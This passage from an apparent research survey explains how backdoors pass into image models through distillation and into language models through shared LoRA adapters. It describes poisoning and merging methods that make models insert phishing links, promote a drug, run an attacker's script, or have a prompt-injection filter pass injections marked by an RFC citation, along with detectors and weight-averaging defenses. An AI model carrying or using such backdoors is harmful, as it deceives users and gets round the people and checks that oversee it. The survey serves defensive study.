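In exchange, the attack is somewhat easier to detect. If the threshold is the top 1% of pictures, the model should mislabel roughly one ordinary picture in a hundred even if the attacker does nothing. Overall accuracy barely changes, and the INK teachers were about as accurate as those with other backdoors. But the model gives these high-contrast pictures the same wrong label, so a user who examined its mistakes might notice the pattern.

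### Distilling without the original data

Privacy rules or licenses often prevent a user from obtaining any suitable pictures. Data-free distillation replaces them with synthetic ones, and here the filter argument fails, because the teacher may help to create its own test inputs. In one common method, a generator looks for pictures x on which teacher T and student S disagree most:

maximize D( T(x) ‖ S(x) )

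D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If a backdoor pattern makes the teacher switch from "cat" to the target label while the student still answers "cat", the two disagree strongly, so pictures containing that pattern score highly. The generator may drift toward producing such pictures, and the student then learns the teacher's answer from them.

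Hong and colleagues tested three data-free methods on their ten backdoored teachers. Depending on the method, three to eight of the backdoors reached the student with an ASR above 90%. The table gives the students' ASRs, in percent, for the generator method above and for distillation on clean pictures. The last column gives the ASRs with a defense that Hong and colleagues developed.

| Trigger | Clean pictures | Synthetic pictures | Synthetic, with defense |
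|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets grid | 4.3 | 96.9 | 0.7 |
| Trojan square, 3 × 3 | 1.7 | 96.8 | 33.3 |
| Trojan watermark | 11.1 | 93.9 | 22.5 |
| Blended pattern | 4.3 | 74.4 | 23.1 |
| Trojan square, 8 × 8 | 17.8 | 57.2 | 9.3 |
| BadNets square | 9.1 | 37.8 | 1.9 |
| Clean-label grid | 2.1 | 17.5 | 10.2 |
| Few altered pixels | 3.7 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| Faint noise | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| Wave pattern | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

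Hong and colleagues think that triggers that cover the whole picture transfer poorly. The wave pattern and the faint noise support this, but the watermark, which they also describe as spread out, transferred almost completely. The teacher also matters, since the BadNets grid reached only 4.6% with a teacher of 40 layers instead of 16.

Backdoors can also spread without generated pictures. Another of the three methods cuts its training pictures from a single large photograph, so the teacher has no influence on them and they contain no planted trigger. The student still learned the backdoors, with an ASR of 99.6% for the BadNets grid and 100% for the watermark. A teacher's probabilities on pictures unlike its training data can apparently carry enough information about the backdoor for a student to learn it.

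The defense, Anti-Backdoor Data-Free Distillation, has two parts. The first makes copies of the teacher and shuffles the channels in their last layers. Shuffling ruins the recognition of ordinary objects, which depends on many channels, but a backdoor that relies on a few strong channels often survives. A synthetic picture that gets the same label from the teacher and the shuffled copies is therefore suspicious, and the method steers the generator away from such pictures or gives them less weight. Late in training, the second part searches for a single pattern that changes the student's answers on as many pictures as possible, then trains the student to ignore it.

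The defense brought every ASR in the table to 33.3% or less, and accuracy fell by about six percentage points on average. Accuracy fell further for pictures cut from a photograph, from 82.3% to 62.3%, while the watermark's ASR fell from 100% to 21.8%. Hong and colleagues add that the method could also remove a backdoor that an owner had planted to prove ownership.

### Poisoned pictures and a clean teacher

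A user may have a trustworthy teacher and still collect the pictures for distillation from the web. Ma, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, studied this case. Their student learns partly from labels and partly from the teacher:

L = (1 − λ) L_label + λ L_teacher

In a traditional attack, someone adds pictures of deer with a small white patch to the training data and labels them "frog". The first term trains the student to learn the backdoor, but the second term counteracts this because the clean teacher still classifies the pictures as deer. As Ma and colleagues raised λ from 0 to 1 on CIFAR-10, the ASR of this attack fell from nearly 100% to nearly zero. A clean teacher therefore protects against ordinary poisoning if the student relies on it heavily.

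Their own attack removes the conflict by making the clean teacher agree with the wrong label. The attacker alters each deer picture slightly until the teacher classifies it as a frog, adds the patch, and keeps only the pictures that the teacher still classifies as frogs. The alterations differ from picture to picture while the patch is always the same, so the student learns to associate the patch with frogs. On deer pictures altered only by adding the patch, the ASR was 99%, even when the student learned only from the teacher.

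The result depends on how the attacker alters the pictures. With one standard technique, the ASR was only 13%, or 6% when the student learned from the teacher alone, probably because the student learned to recognize the alterations instead of the patch. The main experiments also poisoned every deer picture, which would be hard for an outsider to do. But when Ma and colleagues replaced only 10% of the deer pictures, about 500 of the 50,000 pictures in the training set, the ASR was still around 75%. The attacker must know the teacher well enough to fool it reliably, which is easy if the teacher is publicly available to download.

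### Backdoor or adversarial pattern?

*Taught Well Learned Ill* (2025) introduced SCAR, an attack in which the trigger has no effect on the teacher and works only on the distilled student. Even a user who tested the teacher with the trigger would find nothing wrong.

Wang and Zhao explain SCAR in terms of universal adversarial perturbations, long-known patterns that make an ordinary, unpoisoned classifier misread almost any picture. They argue that SCAR first finds such a pattern and then trains the teacher to resist it. The teacher shows this resistance only on pictures containing the pattern. The student trains on clean pictures, so it never learns to resist and is as easy to fool as any other model. If they are right, distillation still worked as a filter, but it removed the teacher's resistance to the pattern.

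They tested this with a simplified version of SCAR that omits the simulated student. With their strongest trigger, the teacher's ASR was 1.5%, while its students' ranged from 84% to 88%. The same trigger made a clean teacher about 90 percentage points more likely to give the target label. Fainter triggers had smaller effects on both clean teachers and students. With a pattern that did not fool clean models, the students' ASR was about 2%. Tests of the simplified version cannot show how much the full method adds, but Wang and Zhao point out that in SCAR's own experiments, the attack failed completely when the trigger was a plain patch.

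Wang and Zhao also rebuilt the 2021 attack by Ge and colleagues, whose code was not public. On CIFAR-10, the trigger fooled clean students 85% to 97% of the time and students of a poisoned teacher 90% to 97% of the time, so the backdoor added almost nothing. On ImageNet-50, a set of larger pictures in 50 classes, the trigger fooled clean models only about 1% of the time, but it fooled students of the poisoned teacher 54% to 96% of the time. Those students had learned the backdoor, but the attack cut the teacher's accuracy from 74% to 27%, and nobody would choose to distill such a model. Some of that damage may come from the rebuilt version, which limited the trigger to about a third of the lowest strength used in the original tests.

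The criticism does not apply to all the earlier results. Hong's students distilled on clean pictures are a good check because they are close to clean models, and any remnant of a backdoor could only raise their ASRs. The 3 × 3 Trojan square fooled them 1.7% of the time, compared with 96.8% for students distilled on synthetic pictures. A universal adversarial pattern would have fooled both groups, so data-free distillation did pass on real backdoors. Ma and colleagues tested their white patch on students that had learned from clean data and found an ASR of about 4% on CIFAR-10. Their results with larger pictures are less clear, because some clean students already gave the target label to 39% of triggered pictures, and poisoning raised this to 98%. INK's higher contrast might confuse a clean model, but there is no obvious reason for it to push nearly every picture into the attacker's chosen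 class.

Wang and Zhao's own attack, BackWeak, shows that a real backdoor can pass through distillation on clean pictures without needing a trigger that also fools clean models. They fine-tuned a clean teacher on poisoned pictures in very small steps. In the main experiments, the trigger fooled clean models at most 6% of the time, while the distilled students had ASRs between 61% and 99.9% on CIFAR-10 and between 70% and 99% on ImageNet-50. Even a plain white square, much like the one in *BadNets*, had ASRs of 75% to 91% on CIFAR-10.

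With larger training steps, the teacher's ASR was 100% but the students' was below 5%. Wang and Zhao suspect that fast training attaches the backdoor to the teacher without disturbing its normal behavior, while slow training also shifts the probabilities it gives on clean pictures. A student that copies those probabilities also copies the backdoor. Two results fit this explanation. The student's ASR was 18.5% when its training gave only a tenth of the weight to the teacher's probabilities and the rest to true labels, compared with 99.5% when the teacher's probabilities got nine tenths. It was also low, at 21.1%, when the user did not flatten the teacher's probabilities before distillation.

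Which defense can work depends on whether the attack uses a backdoor or an adversarial pattern. When Wang and Zhao applied Neural Attention Distillation to a BackWeak teacher before distilling it, the student's attack success rate fell from 97.5% to 3.3%, about the same as for a clean model, and its accuracy fell from 89.8% to 85.7%. Repairing the teacher cannot stop a universal adversarial pattern, because the pattern also fools students whose teachers never had a backdoor.

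## Backdoored LoRA adapters shared as add-ons

Users can download a base language model from its developer and check that the file matches the published one. If they then add a stranger's LoRA adapter, that check doesn't cover the adapter, which can introduce its own backdoor.

Attackers can also get people to try an adapter more easily than a complete language model. Few people have a reason to try a complete model from an unknown uploader when well-known companies offer tested ones. An adapter offers something specific, such as medical knowledge or a character to role-play, and takes little effort to try. In May 2025, Liu, Zhong and colleagues counted 1,909 shared adapters for Meta's Llama-2-7B on Hugging Face, 96% of them LoRA (*LoRATK*, 2025). People mostly run models with these adapters on their own computers, where no service monitors the output.

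### Rewritten poison and fused adapters

Dong, Xue and colleagues (2023) were among the first to study this threat in detail, in *The Philosopher's Stone*. They trained adapters for LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on about 9,800 general instructions and answers. They also trained adapters for ChatGLM2, a smaller Chinese–English model, on 10,000 medical consultations. The LLaMA backdoor inserted a phishing link into the answer, and the ChatGLM2 backdoor recommended a particular company's drug.

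The simplest way to poison an adapter is to add a fixed trigger phrase to some of the questions and a fixed sentence to their answers. On LLaMA this worked well only when about 30% of the examples were poisoned, perhaps because an adapter has few parameters to memorize the link. In Dong and colleagues' first method, POLISHED, a stronger model (GPT-3.5) rewrites the poisoned examples so that the trigger and the attacker's message fit naturally into the text. Rewriting a dataset cost less than $20. POLISHED raised the attack success rate (ASR) on LLaMA but lowered it on the medical data. With 1% of the medical examples poisoned, its ASR was below 20%, compared with over 90% for fixed phrases. GPT-3.5 had worded the drug recommendation differently in nearly every example, and the team found that a consistent opening helps a model memorize the message.

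Their other method, FUSION, turns an existing clean adapter into a malicious one, so the attacker doesn't need a dataset for the victim's task. The attacker first trains a separate adapter on unrelated instructions. For ordinary examples the loss covers the whole answer, but for examples with the trigger it covers only the attacker's message t:

L = − Σ_i log p(t_i | x, t_1 … t_(i−1))

Here x is the text that contains the trigger. Nothing else in the answer counts, so a few training steps create a very strong link, often so strong that the adapter produces the message without the trigger. The attacker then adds this over-poisoned adapter to a popular clean one:

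Δ_final = Δ_poisoned + Δ_clean

The clean adapter restores normal answers. Dong and colleagues think it directs attention to ordinary words, leaving too little for the attacker's message unless the trigger is present.

The methods differ most when the poisoned adapter is combined with another fine-tune. The table gives the average ASR, in percent, across four public fine-tunes of LLaMA when 30% of the attacker's examples are poisoned.

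| Method | 7B | 13B | 33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrases at the end | 0 | 26 | 59 |
| POLISHED, answers paraphrased | 60 | 61 | 85 |
| POLISHED, answers newly written | 10 | 31 | 37 |
| FUSION | 94 | 96 | 100 |

An adapter poisoned with fixed phrases and used alone could produce the attacker's message nearly 100% of the time when triggered, but adding a second fine-tune greatly weakened this ordinary poisoning and, in the smallest model, removed it. FUSION survived because the attacker had made the link between the trigger and the message much stronger than necessary. On ordinary test questions, no adapter produced the message more than 1% of the time.

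Dong and colleagues also connected LLaMA-33B to LangChain, a framework that lets a model run commands on a computer. The trigger was an everyday request to install a popular program, and the backdoor made the model download and run the attacker's script instead. Across 100 paraphrases of the request, the FUSION adapter wrote a working malicious command 86% of the time, compared with 64% for the best adapter made by simple poisoning. Neither adapter did so for any of 100 unrelated requests. When the goal was to send a phishing email, simple poisoning worked 63% of the time and FUSION failed, possibly because the prompt was much longer.

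Continuing to train the adapters on clean data did not remove the backdoors. The attack success rate stayed high after 3,750 additional steps, twice the length of the original training. FUSION was the most resistant.

### One backdoor for many adapters

An attacker who has to tailor the backdoor to each adapter can infect only a few. In *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked whether they could train a backdoor once and add it to any adapter. The idea came from an experiment with a Llama-2-7B mathematics adapter, which they had trained to mention Amazon when answering questions about OpenAI. It did so 92.5% of the time. They then deleted the parts of the adapter that change the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately after the attention layers have gathered information from the others. The rate fell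 to 35%, but the mathematics score did not fall. Deleting any one of the attention parts left the rate at 75% or more. The backdoor and the mathematical skill seemed to be in largely different parts of the adapter.

They next trained an adapter on the backdoor alone and merged it with a clean mathematics adapter, without further training:

W′ = W + (B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂)

The merged adapter mentioned Amazon in 90% of the relevant answers, and its mathematics score fell only from 30.2% to 29.9%. A backdoor that made the model give negative answers about a politician lost more of its effect in merging. The positivity of those answers, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 76 to 51 with the merged adapter and to 32 when the team trained the backdoor directly into the mathematics adapter.

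The 2025 version, LoRATK, extended this to newer models and to three kinds of backdoor, which made the model comply with harmful requests, respond with hostility or refuse to answer. Two changes made the backdoors more likely to survive merging. One was varying the wording of the poisoned answers. When every hostile answer was the same sentence, the attack success rate (ASR) after a simple merge was 0.6%, and paraphrasing the answers in many ways raised it to 28%. More variety does not always help, since Dong's newly written answers varied more than the paraphrased ones but were less likely to survive merging.

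Training the backdoor adapter on only the feed-forward layers produced the larger gain, raising the average ASR on commonsense tasks from 55% to 96% with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, found further evidence that these layers matter. Lelle ran a backdoored adapter on triggered inputs and replaced some of its internal values, four layers at a time, with a clean adapter's values for the same inputs. Replacing the feed-forward output lowered the ASR from 73% to as little as 3%, while replacing an attention component never brought it below 47%. This test used only one pair of adapters.

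The table shows what the feed-forward merge cost in task quality on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. All figures are percentages.

| Task | Score of clean adapter | Score after merge | ASR after merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense reasoning | 87.5 | 84.8 | 95.8 |
| Medical questions | 65.0 | 62.7 | 98.0 |
| Programming | 43.7 | 34.9 | 99.6 |

Nearly all the loss in commonsense reasoning came from one of the five adapter layouts tested, which scored 76% after merging while the others stayed around 87%. The programming adapters lost a fifth of their score, so a user comparing several might well choose a different one. The damage was greater on Mistral-7B-Instruct, where the programming score fell from 34.3% to 19.7%. FUSION kept that score at 30.1% but did worse than LoRATK on Llama.

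Merging was still a better choice for the attacker than most alternatives. When Liu and colleagues continued training clean Llama adapters on poisoned data, the average commonsense score fell from 87.5% to 41.3%. Training on task data and poisoned data together preserved commonsense reasoning but reduced the programming score to 16.9%. It also requires a new training run for every adapter. *JailbreakLoRA*, another study of attacks on shared adapters, attributes this kind of loss to interference between two largely unrelated training goals.

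An adapter that changes the feed-forward layers but only some of the attention matrices is rare on Hugging Face, so a moderator could flag it by its layout alone. Liu and colleagues therefore built a version with the most common layout on newer models. It matched the original on Llama, but on Mistral its attack success rate in commonsense reasoning was 73%, compared with 83% for the original.

### Related base models and stacks of adapters

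People sometimes load an adapter onto a base model other than the one it was made for. In the 2024 study, Liu and colleagues moved backdoored adapters from Llama-2-7B to Llama-2-chat, a version that Meta had trained further for safe conversation. With the mathematics adapter, the backdoor's success rate fell from 92.5% to 60%. With a programming adapter, it fell from 85% to 15%, and even the clean version of that adapter made the chat model worse at programming. In these two cases, the backdoor transferred better when the useful skill did, and people would keep using those combinations.

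Loading a second, clean adapter weakened the backdoors too. The backdoor in the infected mathematics adapter still succeeded 80% of the time when combined with a clean programming adapter, while the success rate for the infected programming adapter fell to 55% with a clean mathematics adapter.

Stacking adapters is especially common in image generation, where users combine them for different objects and styles. *When LoRA Betrays* (2026) tested a backdoor that makes Stable Diffusion v1.5 draw a predefined image when the prompt contains the trigger. With four adapters loaded, the attack success rate fell from 99.8% to 91.6% for an object and from 81.4% to 65.5% for a style. Ordinary images matched their prompts less well in both cases. A user might attribute this to incompatible adapters, since stacking clean ones can cause similar problems.

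In all these stacks, one adapter contains the whole backdoor, so testing it separately with the right trigger would reveal the attack. A set of adapters that are harmful only together would be harder to catch. The formula for merging two adapters shows why this is at least conceivable:

(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

The last two products are in neither adapter, so testing each adapter separately does not cover them. Software that adds B₁A₁ and B₂A₂ directly avoids these products, but later layers can still respond differently to the sum than to either adapter alone. The stacking experiments do not show whether an attacker could exploit this, because they all started with an adapter that was already backdoored.

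### Infecting an adapter without its training data

Copying a popular adapter and adding a backdoor is harder when its creator hasn't released the training data. In *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) use the adapter to generate substitute data. A language model writes prompts based on the adapter's documentation, and the adapted model answers them. For an input x, an adapter of rank r first computes the r numbers in Ax, which B then turns into a change in the layer's output. Chen and colleagues treat these numbers as neurons. They favor prompts that activate neurons earlier prompts did not, and stop generating prompts when new ones no longer make different neurons strongly active. Between 330 and 1,520 examples were enough for the four adapters in the main experiments.

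The attacker poisons up to 30% of these examples and trains a second adapter on them, with the original adapter already merged into the base model. Training at such a high poisoning rate makes the backdoor fire too easily, so the last step blends the two adapters neuron by neuron:

W_i = c_i W_clean,i + (1 − c_i) W_poisoned,i

To set c_i, the attack scales each neuron of the clean adapter up or down and measures how much the model's answers change. Neurons with a large effect stay mostly clean, while the others take more of the poisoned weights. For example, the neuron with the largest effect might be 70% clean and the one with the smallest effect 40% clean. The attacker can adjust these proportions without retraining to reduce false triggers, but the attack then succeeds less often.

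The table compares this attack with FUSION and with continuing to train the published adapter on poisoned data. Each cell gives the ASR followed by the false trigger rate (FTR), in percent.

| Adapter | Further training | FUSION | Causal-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety classifier | 82 / 15 | 55 / 20 | 82 / 7 |
| Chatbot | 86 / 78 | 64 / 39 | 78 / 35 |
| Personal-data masking | 84 / 61 | 31 / 3 | 77 / 18 |
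| Medical advice | 64 / 60 | 21 / 9 | 67 / 34 |

The causal-guided attack has the best balance of the two rates, but only the safety classifier is stealthy. The clean version of that classifier already makes the same mistake on 5% of inputs without the trigger. The chatbot and the medical adapter showed the attacker's behavior on about a third of trigger-free inputs, which an attentive user would notice quickly. FUSION did much worse here than in Dong's experiments, perhaps because these adapters were for different tasks and the attacker had only a small synthetic dataset.

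The causal ranking of neurons also explains only part of the improvement. When Chen and colleagues instead used the same blending proportion for every neuron, tuned to give about the same ASR, the FTRs were 9%, 42%, 32% and 40%. Most of the reduction in FTR compared with further training therefore came from blending a separately trained backdoor with the clean adapter.

Existing detectors missed many of the poisoned adapters. PEFTGuard, which inspects an adapter's weights, missed all of them. LLMScan, which examines the model's internal computation as it runs, caught 72% and 89% of those triggered by a fixed sentence, but only 22% and 25% of those triggered by a topic.

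### How little poison is enough

Lelle measured how few poisoned examples it takes to backdoor an adapter. The adapter turned Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model, into a filter for prompt injections, which are texts written to make a model disregard its instructions. The trigger was a citation of one section of an RFC, a type of numbered document used to define internet standards. The filter was supposed to label a prompt injection as benign if this citation came before it.

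Lelle added different numbers of poisoned examples to 546 clean ones. With 10, the backdoor did nothing. With 15, the average attack success rate over three training runs was 31%. With 19, it was 56%, and with 23, about 4% of the training set, it was 92%. Accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed around 95% throughout.

Between these extremes, results varied widely from run to run. With 22 poisoned examples, the standard deviation was 22 percentage points. Lelle attributes this variation to the choice of examples, but each run also had different starting weights and a different data order, so the experiment can't separate these causes.

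Larger models needed fewer poisoned examples. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, five examples gave an average ASR of 26%, with individual runs between 3% and 58%, and 15 examples gave 96%. Adapter rank also affected the ASR. With 25 examples in the smaller model, the ASR averaged 53% at rank 8 and 100% at ranks 16 and 32, while ordinary accuracy hardly changed. A lower rank therefore gave some protection against a small number of poisoned examples, but an attacker could probably overcome it by adding more.

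These counts are specific to the task. Dong and colleagues needed a far higher proportion of poisoned data to make LLaMA insert a link into free text, which is probably harder to learn than changing a one-word label.

### Near misses and what they reveal

A backdoor trained on one phrase may respond to others. Lelle placed 42 texts before the prompt injections and measured how often the filter labeled the injections benign. The table gives the rates, in percent, for adapters trained with 15, 25 and 50 poisoned examples.

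| Text before the prompt | 15 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact trigger | 25 | 100 | 100 |
| Different RFC citation with section number | 16 | 92 | 96 |
| RFC citation without section number | 11 | 81 | 90 |
| Another standard with section number | 8 | 20 | 17 |
| Section number alone | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Random rare phrase | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The model learned to respond to "RFC" and a number, and largely ignored the rest of the phrase. Lelle had expected it to learn a more general pattern, such as any technical authority followed by a section number. The same training taught Llama 3.2 1B to respond to a common preposition at the start of the phrase. Openings with that word triggered the backdoor about 90% of the time, compared with 5% for other openings. When the trigger was a longer phrase of ordinary English words, Qwen learned a combination of several words. This combination did not carry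 over to any of the other kinds of text, and the average ASR was lower, at 79%.

An FTR measured on general text can therefore make a backdoor look more precise than it is. Dong's adapters almost never misfired on ordinary questions, but one FUSION adapter produced the malicious link for 22 of 600 requests for information, which resembled the trigger in meaning. How much such misfires harm the attacker depends on what the backdoor does. In Lelle's filter, a misfire on a harmless text has no visible effect, because "benign" is the correct answer anyway. A misfire matters only when a real prompt injection happens to cite an RFC, and then it looks like an ordinary mistake. A chatbot that recommends the same drug to patients who never mentioned the trigger is much easier to catch.

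A defender doesn't have to guess the exact trigger, because similar phrases can also activate the backdoor. Lelle's detector places 21 phrases before known prompt injections and records how often each one changes the answer. It flags an adapter if the average rate is unusually high, or if one phrase changes the answer far more often than the average. For the adapter with 15 poisoned examples, the best phrase worked 28% of the time, 21 points above the average of 7%. For a clean adapter, the gap was about 2 points.

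The detector caught all 30 poisoned adapters in the main test. It still caught all 30 after Lelle removed the exact trigger from the list, because five other RFC citations remained. With no RFC citations in the list, it caught 25 or 26, depending on the measure, and the ones it missed had weak backdoors. It also worked on the larger Qwen model and on Llama without a new threshold. But measuring the gap failed completely for the longer English trigger when the list contained nothing similar.

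The detector raised no false alarms, but the test included only four clean adapters, and Lelle used those same four to set the threshold. Even if the threshold had been fixed in advance, four correct results would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 50%. A second detector, which needs no trigger phrases, measures how much the size of the adapter's update varies from one weight matrix to another. It separated the clean and poisoned adapters perfectly on the small Qwen model. It did little better than chance on the larger one, where differences between training runs were larger than the effect of the poison.

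## Averaging models to dilute a backdoor

When Dong's team combined other people's fine-tunes with adapters poisoned using fixed phrases, the backdoors weakened, and in the smallest model they disappeared. A user can try to do this deliberately by merging a suspect model with others until its backdoor is too weak to work.

Two earlier methods were similar. *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) started from two backdoored image models and used a little clean data to train a path of weights between them. Models along the path stayed accurate on ordinary pictures, but their backdoors rarely worked. In *Fine-mixing* (2022), Zhang, Lyu and colleagues replaced a random selection of the suspect model's weights with those of the original pretrained BERT, reset the embeddings of 200 suspicious words and trained the result on 64 clean examples. On short movie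 reviews, the average success rate of seven attacks fell from 100% to 16.6%, and accuracy fell from 91.7% to 89.5%. Fine-tuning on clean data without mixing left all seven attacks with a 100% success rate.

Both methods require clean data and some training. *Here's a Free Lunch* (Arora, He and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defense that needs neither. Weight averaging (WAG) takes a simple average of the weights of several models trained for the same task. The user doesn't need to know which models have backdoors, and all of them may have one, provided the backdoors differ.

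### The arithmetic of dilution

Suppose a trigger adds 10 to a model's score for the attacker's label, and the correct label leads by 4 without it. The trigger changes the prediction if it adds more than 4. If the user averages this model equally with one that doesn't respond to the trigger, the trigger adds about 5, which is still enough. If the user averages it with five such models, the trigger adds 10/6, or about 1.7, which is too little. The correct label still leads by 4 without the trigger, because all six models have learned the task and each gives that label a lead of 4.

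Some inputs are easier to flip than others, so the ASR should fall over a range of weights, not at a single point, though the fall can still be steep. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) took a model whose backdoor was designed for merging and averaged it with different numbers of other models. The ASR was 91.7% with two models in the average and 87.5% with three, but 16.7% with four, 4.2% with five and zero with six or seven.

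Adding models dilutes the backdoor only because averaging lowers each model's weight. Under task arithmetic with a fixed coefficient of 0.3, the trigger in the example would add 3 whether the user merged two models or twenty.

Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023), in *Fuse to Forget*, had already tested whether averaging models removes what only one of them has learned and keeps what they have all learned. They trained six BERT models on movie reviews, each with a different shortcut, such as choosing the label by which of two special tokens came last. The averaged model lost nearly all the shortcuts and classified ordinary reviews slightly better than the separate models did. When two models shared one shortcut and each also had its own, averaging slightly weakened the shared shortcut and mostly erased the others.

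The arithmetic also assumes that scores change in proportion to the weights, which is only roughly true of real networks. Take two layers, W₁ and W₂, that a fine-tune changes by ΔW₁ and ΔW₂. Without any nonlinear step between them, their combined effect is

(W₂ + ΔW₂)(W₁ + ΔW₁) = W₂W₁ + W₂ΔW₁ + ΔW₂W₁ + ΔW₂ΔW₁

Halving both changes cuts the two middle terms in half and the last term to a quarter. Li, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching*, measured these terms for pairs of attention matrices in RoBERTa-large and found that the last was less than 4% as large as the middle two combined. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, found a similar regularity in whole networks. When they interpolated the weights of two fine-tunes of the same base model, the internal features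 at each layer were often close to an interpolation of the two models' features. Small deviations can still add up over many layers, so the example explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

### Results on classifiers

Arora and colleagues trained five backdoored BERT models on short movie reviews from the SST-2 dataset, poisoning 20% of the training data for each. The triggers were rare words, an inserted sentence, a sentence structure, a pattern of synonyms, and a set of words associated with the target label. The table shows the ASR of each backdoor, in percent, before and after averaging. The last column shows how often a clean model assigns the attacker's label to the same triggered reviews.

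| Trigger | No defense | With one clean model | Five backdoored models | All six models | Clean model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100.0 | 59.3 | 17.3 | 12.7 | 8.6 |
| Inserted sentence | 100.0 | 34.7 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Sentence structure | 95.7 | 38.5 | 20.6 | 19.2 | 16.8 |
| Synonyms | 97.9 | 66.1 | 37.2 | 32.0 | 21.5 |
| Associated words | 81.5 | 58.0 | 48.6 | 47.5 | 41.4 |

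Averaging five backdoored models worked better for every trigger than averaging one of them with a clean model. This is the strongest evidence for the defense, because a user who could identify a clean model would not need to merge it with a suspect one.

A clean model's rate is the lowest these figures can be expected to reach, because the test counts every triggered input that receives the attacker's label, whatever the reason. Clean models give some inputs that label by mistake, and some triggers change what the text means. In a published example of the associated-words attack, the original review calls a film brilliant when it "hits its mark", and the altered version changes this to "misses its mark". A model with no backdoor might call the altered review negative. Merging can remove the response to a trigger, but we have no reason to expect it to correct ordinary errors of this kind.

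The floor also changes how the results on different tasks compare. The next table gives the average ASR (%) over the five attacks when all six models are merged. The tasks are detecting offensive tweets (OLID), sorting news by topic (AG News), and judging whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI).

| Dataset | Before merging | After merging | Clean model | Remainder above clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
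| SST-2 | 95.0 | 23.1 | 18.4 | 4.7 |
| OLID | 96.8 | 50.5 | 42.4 | 8.1 |
| AG News | 91.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| QNLI | 98.9 | 26.5 | 15.4 | 11.1 |

After merging, half the attacks on OLID still succeed, but the backdoors account for only about eight percentage points of that, because the clean model already labels 42.4% of these offensive tweets as harmless. The defense did worst on QNLI when measured by this excess over the clean model's rate. Accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changed, rising by one percentage point on OLID and falling by 0.6 on QNLI.

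The choice of partner matters as well as its weight. Arora and colleagues averaged the model containing the rare-word backdoor with one clean model at a time, giving each a weight of 1/2. The ASR was 59.3% with the clean SST-2 model, but 78.0% with a partner trained on Amazon reviews, 84.8% with Yelp and 99.5% with IMDb. A partner trained on different text may give the correct label a smaller lead on short reviews, which would make it easier for the trigger to change the prediction. Averaging the backdoored model with the Amazon, Yelp and IMDb models together reduced the ASR to 13.1%.

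More elaborate merging methods were no better. With all six SST-2 models, the average ASR was 23.1% for plain averaging and 22.8% for TIES, which discards small weight changes and resolves sign conflicts before merging. With only two models, TIES can do much worse. When Li and colleagues merged a clean RoBERTa-large model with one that had a rare-word backdoor, the ASR was 69.2% with TIES and 39.3% with plain averaging.

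### Larger models and poisoned judges

The defense also worked on larger classifiers. Arora and colleagues repeated the six-model merge with RoBERTa-large, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, training the last two with LoRA. On SST-2, the ASR of the rare-word backdoor fell to 8.1%, 7.0% and 5.0%, respectively.

In an appendix, they took backdoored language models made by other researchers and merged each with one clean model. The first had learned to judge any text containing a trigger phrase positively. Merging reduced its ASR from 92% to 18%, close to the clean model's 15%. A model from a trojan-detection competition produced a fixed malicious text in response to its triggers, and its ASR fell from 98.5% to 2.0%. A third had learned to mention McDonald's more often. This was a weak test because the model mentioned McDonald's in only 3.4% of its answers before merging, compared with 0.2% afterward.

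Merging with a single clean model was therefore enough in these cases, though not for BERT. The experiments differ in model, task and trigger, so the reason is unclear. For anyone who already had the clean model, merging also lowered performance. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the clean competition model scored 61.8%, the backdoored one 50.0% and the merged one 55.5%.

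In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied averaging to language models that judge other models' answers. Their attacker trains a judge to favor any answer containing a rare word, then makes a competing model include that word in everything it writes. Tong and colleagues poisoned two judges based on Mistral-7B, one that scores single answers from 1 to 5 and one that picks the better of two answers. Developers already merge these two kinds of judges to get one model that can do both tasks, so the defense fits existing practice.

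Merging completely repaired the judge's scoring. The poisoned judge gave the attacker's answers the top score 93.8% of the time, while the merged judge never did, and the average score fell from 4.9 to 1.6. The merged judge also agreed somewhat more often with GPT-4o-mini's scores for ordinary answers. Merging only partly repaired comparisons between two answers. The attacker's model won 95.0% of comparisons before merging and 58.8% afterward, compared with 22.5% before any poisoning. In a milder attack, where the attacker could insert the trigger but not change the grades in the training data, merging raised the attacker's win rate from 31.2% to 46.2%. Both judges had learned the same trigger word, which may have helped the backdoor survive in comparisons, but this did not affect scoring.

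### What the defense assumes

Averaging needs enough compatible models, and Arora's method also requires them to produce the same kind of output. The team easily found eight BERT sentiment classifiers on Hugging Face, though with little information about their training. Merging a backdoored model with each of the 28 possible pairs greatly reduced the ASR. Users of less common models may find only one compatible model. When Li and colleagues averaged two RoBERTa-large models, one with a rare-word backdoor and one with a synonym backdoor, the ASRs were still 74.0% and 50.3%. With three backdoored models, the average ASR was between 9.2% and 20.7%, depending on the combination.

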